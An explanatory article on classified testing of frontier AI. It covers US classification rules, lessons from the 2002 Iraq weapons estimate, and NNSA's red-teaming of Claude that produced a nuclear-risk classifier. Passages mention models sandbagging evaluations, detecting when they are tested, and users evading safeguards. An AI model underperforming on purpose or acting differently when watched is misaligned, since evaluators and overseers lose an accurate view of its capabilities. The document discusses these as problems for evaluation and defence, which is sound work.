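# Classified testing and other national-security practices in the assessment of advanced AI

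## What security practices are and why they are applied to AI

National-security practices in AI assessment are methods that governments borrow from intelligence and defence to assess how dangerous a model is. Officials write tests and keep the questions secret, vet the staff who run the tests, and share the findings with a short list of readers. They sometimes also weigh the evidence the way an intelligence agency weighs reports about a foreign weapons programme. They apply these methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The dangers are mostly cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments kept secrets about long before AI.

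President Donald Trump gave the official American reason in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Advanced AI makes the country stronger, he wrote, but it also brings "new national security considerations". In section 3 of the same White House order he told several departments, working partly through the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The idea is older than the order. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, describe a presidential memorandum of October 2024 that already had two tracks: unclassified tests by a civilian institute, and "complementary voluntary classified testing" by other agencies. (Both researchers work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models.)

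### How the United States classifies information

Congress has passed laws on parts of the handling of classified information, but presidents write most of the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The main text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office in the National Archives, which publishes the order, oversees the classification system. The Trump and Biden administrations both kept the order, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act.

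Under the order, an official may classify information only when four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall within one of eight categories. Finally, the official must judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security and be able to identify or describe that damage.

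Several of the eight categories clearly fit AI testing: cryptology, scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. The ownership condition is harder to apply. Private companies build frontier models, and on the face of it the government can't classify what a company learns from testing its own model. That changes once an agency runs the test or supplies the questions. Government contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

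The classification level depends on the harm a leak could cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. By default, classification ends after ten years, which is far longer than any AI model has stayed at the frontier. The maximum is 25 years, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

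The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials designated by the President can classify information, as can people to whom they delegate that authority in writing. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified material, even without this authority, must carry its markings into the new document. An analyst's memo about a secret test result is therefore also secret, at least in the passages that draw on it. An official may also classify a set of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that no single fact reveals. This rule could apply to a bank of questions about weapons, assembled from open journals to test AI models.

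Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition, and they may not classify basic research with no clear link to national security. It is hard to check whether they follow these rules. People who already hold the information may challenge its status without retribution and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but they have to know or guess that a record exists. If its existence is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record.

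### Clearance, need to know and secure rooms

A person needs three things to see classified information: a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning a duty that requires the information. A virologist with a clearance who could spot mistakes in a classified evaluation of an AI model still can't read it unless her work requires it.

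A clearance involves a background investigation, a decision on the results, and continuous vetting afterwards. It is hard to say how long it takes to get one. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. Much of what Congress and the public were told about 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. This uncertainty is a problem for a testing body that wants to hire specialists from industry and have them cleared before the next model comes out.

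Officials can restrict access further by creating a special access programme when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal rules for its classification level seem too weak. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may deny access to everyone at the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, except its director. However, in an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without a clearance.

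Classified information also needs a classified environment, meaning approved rooms, networks and computers. The strictest requirements apply to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that agencies split into compartments with separate access lists. Under ODNI's *ICD 705*, a directive for the US intelligence agencies, staff may process, store, use or discuss such material only in an accredited facility. The facility can be a single room or an entire installation, according to NIST's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*. Separate rules cover the computers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 formally made the NSA the national manager for their cybersecurity, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

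Frontier models normally run in commercial data centres, so a tester with classified questions must either bring the model into an approved environment or find a way to ask the questions without the company reading them.

### What the public can ask for

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), any person may request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The Act does not cover companies' own files. It also has nine exemptions, which CSOSA, the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, lists in plain language on its page *FOIA*.

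Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information only if officials have properly classified it. The Department of Justice stresses that it isn't enough that they could have done so. However, an agency may classify a document after someone requests it, provided that the agency has never released it and that the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official directs the classification document by document.

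In court, the agency only has to show that harm can reasonably be expected, and judges accept that any such prediction is partly speculative. Perlin (2020), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, calls the exemption "nearly impenetrable" and reports that many commentators suspect judges of rubber-stamping the government's arguments. But in one case in the Department of Justice guide, *Rosenberg v. Department of Defense*, the court accepted the claim of harm for some records and rejected it for others. Still, a requester who can't see the document can't easily dispute the harm the agency predicts from its release.

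Agencies can also withhold unclassified test results under exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial information whose release could hurt a company, and Exemption 5 covers opinions and recommendations shared within or between agencies. A civilian agency's unclassified memo about a company's unreleased model could plausibly fall under both Exemptions 4 and 5.

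### Unclassified but restricted

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a category between classified and public information. The National Archives' *About Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy but isn't classified under Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act, a 1954 law with its own classified category for nuclear data. Agencies used to create their own labels for this kind of material. The detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) replaced these, and an agency may now restrict unclassified information only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. Officials can share CUI with a contractor or research partner, preferably under a written agreement about how to handle it.

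Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) does not include what an AI company keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from the government or the company produced it on the government's behalf. A CUI label also does not exempt a document from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). To withhold the document, the agency must look at its content and find an exemption that applies.

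Classification levels differ between countries. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, with extra markings for sensitive and commercial material. In 2024, Pistillo and Stix thought the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, most likely treated information from developers as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is restricted but well below Secret.

### What a capability evaluation is

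A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whatever its developer intends. A tester might give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and then write code that exploits it. Or the tester might pose laboratory problems that normally require a trained virologist and compare the model's answers with those of experts. Often the test targets a simpler skill that the dangerous one depends on. Pistillo and Stix use the example of a burglar, who needs locksmithing to empty a vault and steady hands to pick locks. They want developers to test for such "precursory capabilities" and report them early, with tighter protection for the information as a model gets closer to the dangerous skill.

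Released models come with safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop them from giving dangerous help. Testers often want a version without them, because a model's refusal to answer a question about nerve agents shows only that the safeguard worked on that attempt, not what the model knows. Users also find wordings that get around safeguards, and a thief with a copy of the model's files could train them away. In its 2023 safety policy, OpenAI committed to publishing scorecards of a model's risk before and after its protective measures. Outside testers can usually get a version without safeguards only from the developer, so the test depends on the company's cooperation.

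A test result can itself be dangerous. If a model correctly repairs a faulty step in a weapon design, the transcript contains part of a weapon design. So does the answer key, because marking the test requires a written correct answer. If a model finds a new flaw in widely used software, the proof that it succeeded is a description of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Thresholds create a different hazard. If a certain score triggers extra duties or delays a release, a developer who knows the score and the questions can tune a model to land just under it. The model might also underperform deliberately without being prompted. Pistillo and Stix include lying about one's capabilities, or "sandbagging", among the skills that evaluators should look for. A pass rate alone reveals much less than a transcript or an answer key, which is a reason to ask which parts of a secret evaluation need to be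 secret.

### Four practices that people run together

"Classified testing" can mean several things, including a test whose questions, method or pass mark are secret, though the score may be public. School examinations work this way until the day pupils sit them. This secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions measure what the examiner thinks they measure.

When results are secret, the method can still appear in a published paper, while the findings go only to officials or to the developer. Other researchers could then repeat the work if they had the same model, but they usually don't have access to it before release.

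Restricted sharing means passing findings only to selected recipients, such as from a company to an agency, from one agency to another, or from a government to its allies. The findings need not be classified. A company that tells only one agency about a flaw is sharing in a restricted way, perhaps with no more than a confidentiality agreement. Intelligence services share reports more widely by using a "tearline", a portion of the report that gives the substance but leaves out sensitive sources and methods. Pistillo and Stix suggest that AI institutes could use tearlines with one another. An unclassified summary serves the same purpose for the public.

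Intelligence-style analysis is a way of reaching a judgement in which analysts combine evidence of mixed reliability, state how confident they are, and record who disagrees. It doesn't require any particular degree of secrecy and can be done entirely from newspapers. Analysts with a security clearance still need good method, because they can reach wrong judgements even with access to every secret source.

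### The claims on each side

The case for secrecy and the case for openness both rest on claims about what happens in practice, and a claim may hold for one kind of test and fail for another. The cases that follow put them to the test. Defenders of secrecy make four main claims:

- Secrecy protects hazardous knowledge, because an attacker can't copy a weapon detail or use a software flaw that he never sees.
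- It prevents gaming, since a developer can't train a model for questions, or hold it under a threshold, that the developer doesn't know.
- Companies are more candid with a discreet body than with the public, and more candid still, Pistillo and Stix argue, when that body has no power to punish them.
- It denies rivals, whether foreign governments or competing firms, a reading of how far a model has got, which might otherwise push them to race.

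Defenders of openness answer with four of their own:

- Outsiders find errors that the people who made the test have missed.
- Science accumulates only when researchers can repeat and improve on one another's published work.
- Officials answer for their decisions when the public can see the evidence behind them.
- Allies and citizens have grounds to trust a result when they, or someone they choose, can check it.

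## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the standards for intelligence analysis

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, a classified paper that gives the agencies' collective judgement on a question and records any agency's disagreement in footnotes. Searches after the 2003 invasion did not find the weapons. Few classified risk assessments have failed so publicly, and the rules American analysts now follow when writing about uncertain dangers come largely from this failure.

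### A rushed estimate

Officials who manage these estimates ideally want about three months for each. In September 2002, Congress was debating military action against Iraq, and four senators asked for an estimate immediately. Work began by 12 September, and the heads of the intelligence agencies approved the text on 1 October. To save time, the drafters borrowed language from earlier papers, held one all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts and skipped the usual reviews by peers and outside experts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A senior official involved told the committee's staff that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus".

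Most of what the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War, and United Nations inspectors had left the country in December 1998. The analysts knew that Iraq had had weapons programmes, had lied about them, and was trying to import equipment with both civilian and military uses. They didn't know what Iraq wanted the equipment for, or whether it had kept its old weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had some, but criticised the analysts for writing that Iraq "has" them, which presented a judgement as a known fact.

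The committee blamed this partly on "group think", a shared presumption so strong that analysts read ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence against it. They explained gaps in the evidence by writing that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid the rest so well, and they did not explain that the programmes might have been dormant. Once analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, it's hard to see what could change their minds. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging shared assumptions but did not use them.

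### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons rested "almost exclusively" on a single informant codenamed Curveball, according to a presidential commission whose findings were reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. He was also the main source when Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations illustrations of Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories and described an accident in one of them that had killed 12 people. His claims had problems from an early stage, but nobody passed the doubts about him on to Powell.

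The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that most of the reporting on a mobile programme came from one human source to whom the US agencies never had direct access, so they had to rely on someone else's account of what he had said. A security clearance was little help to the officials who read the estimate, because even the classified text did not properly explain how unreliable some of the key sources were.

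### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had also been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. These could serve as rotors in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, or as parts for conventional rockets. The estimate said that "most agencies" saw the purchases, along with some other equipment, as compelling evidence of a nuclear programme.

That majority depended on which agencies the estimate counted. Four of the agencies involved analyse intelligence from every kind of source, and they split evenly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably weren't. The estimate reached "most" by adding the NSA and the agency that collects satellite imagery, neither of which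 does this kind of analysis. The Department of Energy still agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's bureau dissented on that. With the government's own specialists divided over the tubes, it seems unlikely that every outside expert would have agreed with the majority.

The public version said that most "intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. It didn't name the agencies on either side. Officials told the committee that they never revealed such disagreements in unclassified papers, because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would find believable. This is a serious argument for secrecy in general, but it doesn't apply here, because the public paper had already revealed the cover story by mentioning conventional weapons. The paper left out that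 the nuclear experts were the ones who thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

### How the caveats disappeared

The public version, a white paper, came out on 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate. An analyst had started drafting the white paper in May, after a request from a White House committee. Officials later decided to declassify the estimate's key judgements and use them as the paper's summary. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two texts and found that many of the estimate's caveats were missing from the white paper.

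| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
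| Small drone | Probably for biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents; no footnote |
| Biological attack on the US | Possible if the regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | "Potentially against the U.S. Homeland", with no such conditions |

The official in charge of the white paper said he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because nobody knew yet whose name would be on it. He thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was a judgement. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably". An editor who wanted only to remove "we" could have used such words in 2002.

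Removing the words "we judge" protected no sources or methods, but it did mislead the public. The committee concluded that the white paper misrepresented the agencies' judgements to readers who had no access to the more careful version. Because that version was secret, those readers couldn't notice the difference.

### What the investigators found

The committee's staff spent twelve months on the review, interviewed more than 200 people and read over 30,000 pages. They found that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, but that the judgements about missiles were reasonable. They found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors. The White House refused to show them the president's relevant daily intelligence briefings, so they couldn't fully determine what policymakers had been told.

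The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much the judgements relied on assumptions. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that the analysts had believed what they wrote. Among its 74 recommendations, it urged policymakers to press analysts harder, "sometimes to the point of discomfort".

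The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, objected that the commission's mandate was deliberately limited to examining the intelligence agencies. If the White House had caused the problem by pushing too hard, the commission's advice to push harder might make it worse, and its report gave no way to tell whether White House pressure was the cause. This criticism of the recommendation seems right to me, though it doesn't show that the White House did push too hard.

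The Senate committee reviewed the politicians' own claims later, and finished only in June 2008. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee found several specific claims by the administration about Iraq's weapons had no support in the intelligence available at the time. So the agencies overstated their evidence, and officials sometimes went beyond what the agencies had said. Investigators with clearances and the authority to ask for documents established this after the war had started.

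### Directive 203

Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring regular evaluation of how well the agencies' analysis is done, including whether analysts properly express uncertainty. The National Intelligence University, which lists the Iraq estimate among those with unexplained confidence language, traces the agencies' common standards of 2007 to this law. The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and amended since. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

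Several of its rules seem to address problems with the Iraq estimate. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including a source's access to the facts, motives and possible bias. They must distinguish evidence, assumptions and judgements, and explain how a judgement would be affected if an assumption proved false. They should assess plausible alternative explanations and name indicators, meaning observable events that would change their minds. They should tell readers when two agencies differ significantly, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They also shouldn't avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong.

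For probability, they must use one of two sets of words, each tied to a range:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

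Confidence describes the basis for a judgement, such as the amount and quality of the evidence, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that a well-tested coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst might also call an attack very likely but have low confidence in that figure because it rests on one informant. To prevent confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

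### A vague warning, rewritten

Take the warning "Model X could pose a serious cyber risk to hospitals." Almost nothing that happens later could show it to be wrong, and two readers could take "could" to mean 5 percent and 60 percent. Here is how an analyst might write it under the directive, with invented evidence:

> Criminals without specialist training will probably use Model X to break into at least one US hospital network within twelve months of its release. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. In our tests, the model without safeguards wrote working attacks for 22 of 40 known software flaws. With safeguards on, outside testers still obtained working attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. One informant reports that a criminal group plans to use the model, but we have not been able to question him and give his report little weight. We assume that the developer will release the model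 with its present safeguards. We would lower our estimate if the developer strengthened them, and raise it if reliable ways around them went on sale. Criminals may keep using older tools that already work, so an absence of such attacks would not show that the model is incapable of them. In March we judged such a break-in unlikely, and we have changed our judgement because of the new test results. One agency disagrees and sees a roughly even chance, because it expects hospitals to repair the flaws quickly.

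"Probably" now means 55 to 80 percent, and the judgement says where the event would happen and by when. A reader can see that the judgement would still hold if the informant were lying. An official preparing a public summary could remove the informant and the details of the attacks, but would have no security reason to remove "probably", the level of confidence or the dissent.

### Do the methods work?

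Checking whether an analyst followed these rules is easier than checking whether the rules make analysts more accurate. The Senate committee pointed out that meticulous analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right.

Researchers can test analysts' accuracy by comparing many past forecasts with events. If the analysts are well calibrated, between 55 and 80 of every 100 things they called "likely" should have happened. Researchers can also score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Neither method works for a forecast that something "could" happen, because "could" doesn't specify a probability or a range.

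Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the agencies never did enough testing of this sort on their own methods. In their account, the norms of good analysis came from prominent insiders who had keen psychological insights but didn't turn them into testable hypotheses. The agencies relied on these insiders' prestige instead of systematically testing the training and judgement aids they recommended. Mandel and Tetlock offer the hypothesis that some current best practices could even be making analysis worse, an uncomfortable possibility for anyone who wants to copy these practices into AI assessment.

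The aids include structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation does little to distinguish between them, and the analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the Iraqi case, all of the dual-use equipment had conventional military or industrial uses, so buying it fitted both a weapons programme and an innocent explanation. A table filled in honestly would have made this obvious, but the same analysts would have filled it in, and a strong enough presumption could have shaped their marks too.

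Even checking compliance with the American standards is difficult. Marcoci and colleagues studied whether people could apply them reliably when rating intelligence reports. According to a summary in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters did poorly, and reliable assessments required a group of three or more. One reviewer's approval of a classified AI assessment is therefore weak evidence that it meets the standard, let alone that it is correct.

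### What carries over to AI

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) borrows from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. It proposes that the government run regular drills and agree in advance on "triggers", developments that would set an emergency plan in motion. These triggers serve much the same purpose as the indicators in Directive 203, and they are useful because they are written down before officials have a stake in explaining them away.

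Some of the most useful indicators would be invisible from outside a company. In one of the paper's imagined scenarios, an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold, up from two to three times with the previous generation. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and auditors stationed inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

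Interviews raise the Curveball problem again, because an employee may have a grievance, a large shareholding or only second-hand knowledge. Officials should take the usual precautions: question several people directly and separately, record how each of them knows what they claim, and look for documents or test results that could disprove those claims.

Red teaming also applies to AI assessment, though the term has two meanings. In AI, a red team usually attacks a model to find out where its safeguards fail, while in intelligence it may also be a group that argues against the prevailing view. An AI testing body needs both kinds, since successful attacks on a model don't show that the testers have drawn the right conclusion from them. The Iraq case suggests that the second kind has to be mandatory, because the analysts of 2002 had such procedures and didn't use them.

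The biggest difference is that testers can put questions to a model directly. When analysts drafted the estimate in September 2002, no UN inspectors were in Iraq to visit suspect factories, and nobody could test how the country's history would have gone under a different government. Testers with access to a model can repeat a task a thousand times, change one condition, or give the same task to a second laboratory. Expert judgment is a poor substitute for measurement where measurement is possible. Secrecy is also less of an excuse for leaving an error uncorrected, because a second cleared team can repeat a test that the public can't see.

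Direct testing has limits, however. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the model can tell when it is being evaluated, so its behaviour in a test may not show how it would behave elsewhere. A poor score can mean that the model lacks a skill, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model held back. Testers who always assume the model held back will repeat the reasoning of 2002, when analysts treated a lack of evidence as proof that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. They need to decide beforehand what result would persuade them that the skill is absent. Tests also cannot show who will misuse a model or what a rival state has built in secret, so analysts assessing a hidden foreign AI programme are in much the same position as those who assessed Iraq.

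### AI in the 2026 threat assessment

The US agencies publish an unclassified threat assessment every year. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) says that AI and quantum computing "are expected to have a significant impact on national security". This statement gives no probability or date, and it is hard to imagine what would count against it. The assessment is more precise on other subjects. For instance, it says that instability in several countries, particularly Cuba and Haiti, will "almost certainly" continue in 2026, which means a probability of at least 95 percent on the directive's scale.

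AI is much more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two years' assessments, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as the most capable competitor to the United States. They also wrote that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and warned about the risks of autonomy in weapons.

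Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation, which had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing on the threat assessment. Analysts may have concluded that the danger had shrunk, or somebody may have decided to omit it. Under Directive 203, analysts should explain changes in their major judgements, but the public has nothing to check when a topic is dropped without comment. The agencies offered policymakers additional information "in a classified setting".

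## Nuclear-weapons testing of Claude with the US nuclear security agency

The case for testing AI in secret is strongest for nuclear weapons. To find out whether its model could help someone build a bomb, a company needs hard questions and the correct answers to them. The US government guards those answers closely, and under American law they would be secret even if the company's own physicists worked them out from textbooks. In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop their spread. Anthropic said it couldn't easily do this testing alone because nuclear information is sensitive.

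### Secret from birth

Information about nuclear weapons doesn't have to meet the usual conditions for classification, such as an official's decision or government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a separate category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except information that officials have removed from the category.

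*Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (Wellerstein, 2022) describes an odd feature of Restricted Data. An official who reads a document looks for Restricted Data that is already there, rather than deciding to make its contents Restricted Data. Congress deliberately made the secrecy as wide as possible and allowed the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, only to narrow it, so that the commission could not keep expanding its own powers. The president's only explicit role in declassifying such data is to break a tie between the Energy and Defense departments.

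The secrecy rules also apply no matter who produced the information. Wellerstein, a historian, writes that if he came up with a weapon design on his own, he would have to protect it or risk a fine or prison. Until 1969 he could have faced execution. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret".

In the 1960s the government ran something close to a capability evaluation under this rule, using two physicists instead of a model, to find out whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from open sources. The physicists needed clearances because the law would treat whatever they developed as secret, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). After three person-years of work they had a credible design. The Energy Department released part of the 1967 summary report in 1995.

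An AI developer today has much the same problem. It can ask its model questions from the open literature. But an accurate answer key to the hard questions is Restricted Data as soon as someone writes it, and so is a correct answer from the model. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that gives out bomb-building instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The Act punishes people who communicate such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson point out that developers have publicly warned about nuclear misuse of their models, which would make it harder for them to claim they had no such reason.

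In practice, a company without weapons designers on its staff also can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and a cleared expert who grades the answer for the company may reveal a secret by doing so.

### What the *Progressive* case showed

In February 1979 the monthly magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article about how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

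The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that nobody had put these concepts together in print. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, agreed and blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country build one faster by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that this error could be corrected later, while a nuclear war could not be undone.

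The injunction lasted about six months. While it was in force, the magazine asked Warren to lift it, and he responded in a classified opinion that the defendants could not get permission to read. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources for the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a private citizen's letter that also revealed the secret. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979.

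No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional, though Wellerstein thinks the appeals judges were leaning towards doubting it. The government also struggled to connect general drawings of a weapon with any specific future harm. Since then the department has mostly used the rule to encourage voluntary compliance. The claim that a company can't lawfully write a full nuclear test therefore relies on the government's own reading of the law, which is largely untested in court and which few companies would want to challenge.

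The government also harmed itself by suing, because its objections confirmed that Morland was broadly right. His account is now the one people find by default when they look up how the bomb works. An expert who publicly identified an AI model's wrong answers would similarly help readers correct them. The expert therefore has to mark the answers in private, and would have to even if the courts struck down the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule.

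### The tests of 2024 and 2025

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot programme later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. The staff worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

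This arrangement puts the model where the classified information is held, so the testers can ask whatever they like and judge the answers with full knowledge of the subject. The agency doesn't have to show the company the questions or the scores.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Its later account of the partnership says that NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models. The account does not say how many people took part, whether they had access to a version without safeguards, or whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more knowledgeable than its predecessor.

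### From a secret to a filter

NNSA did give Anthropic one thing the company could use and talk about, a list of nuclear risk indicators based on the year of red teaming. These are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with Anthropic's team. That doesn't make the list public, and Anthropic hasn't said exactly what the level was.

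A central bank tells shopkeepers how to spot a forged banknote, but not how to print a convincing one. Similarly, a company can use an indicator to recognize that a certain kind of question is a bad sign without learning the correct answer or why it matters.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless in real time. NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used these to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether each label was right. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and it and NNSA repeated the cycle.

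Classified knowledge thus shaped the classifier twice, through the list and through the experts' corrections, and NNSA didn't have to explain its reasons either time. Some information must still leak, since the list shows which topics worry the experts. A classifier that visibly blocked certain questions would also reveal something to users who probed it, a small-scale version of what happened with Morland's article. But Anthropic describes a tool for monitoring conversations and identifying misuse, which needn't show users which questions it flags.

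### How well the classifier works

Anthropic published its results in August 2025. The test set contained just over 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

Harmful prompts made up about 73 percent of that set, judging by the classifier's error rates. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. These misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole set, and 0.038 ÷ 0.052 is about 0.73. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

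Eighty benign prompts are a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. If the classifier's true false-alarm rate were 1 percent, it would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them. A 1 percent rate would matter a lot in practice, because harmless conversations make up a much larger share of real traffic than of the test set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics for every 10 dangerous ones. The classifier would flag nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and 1,000 of the harmless ones.

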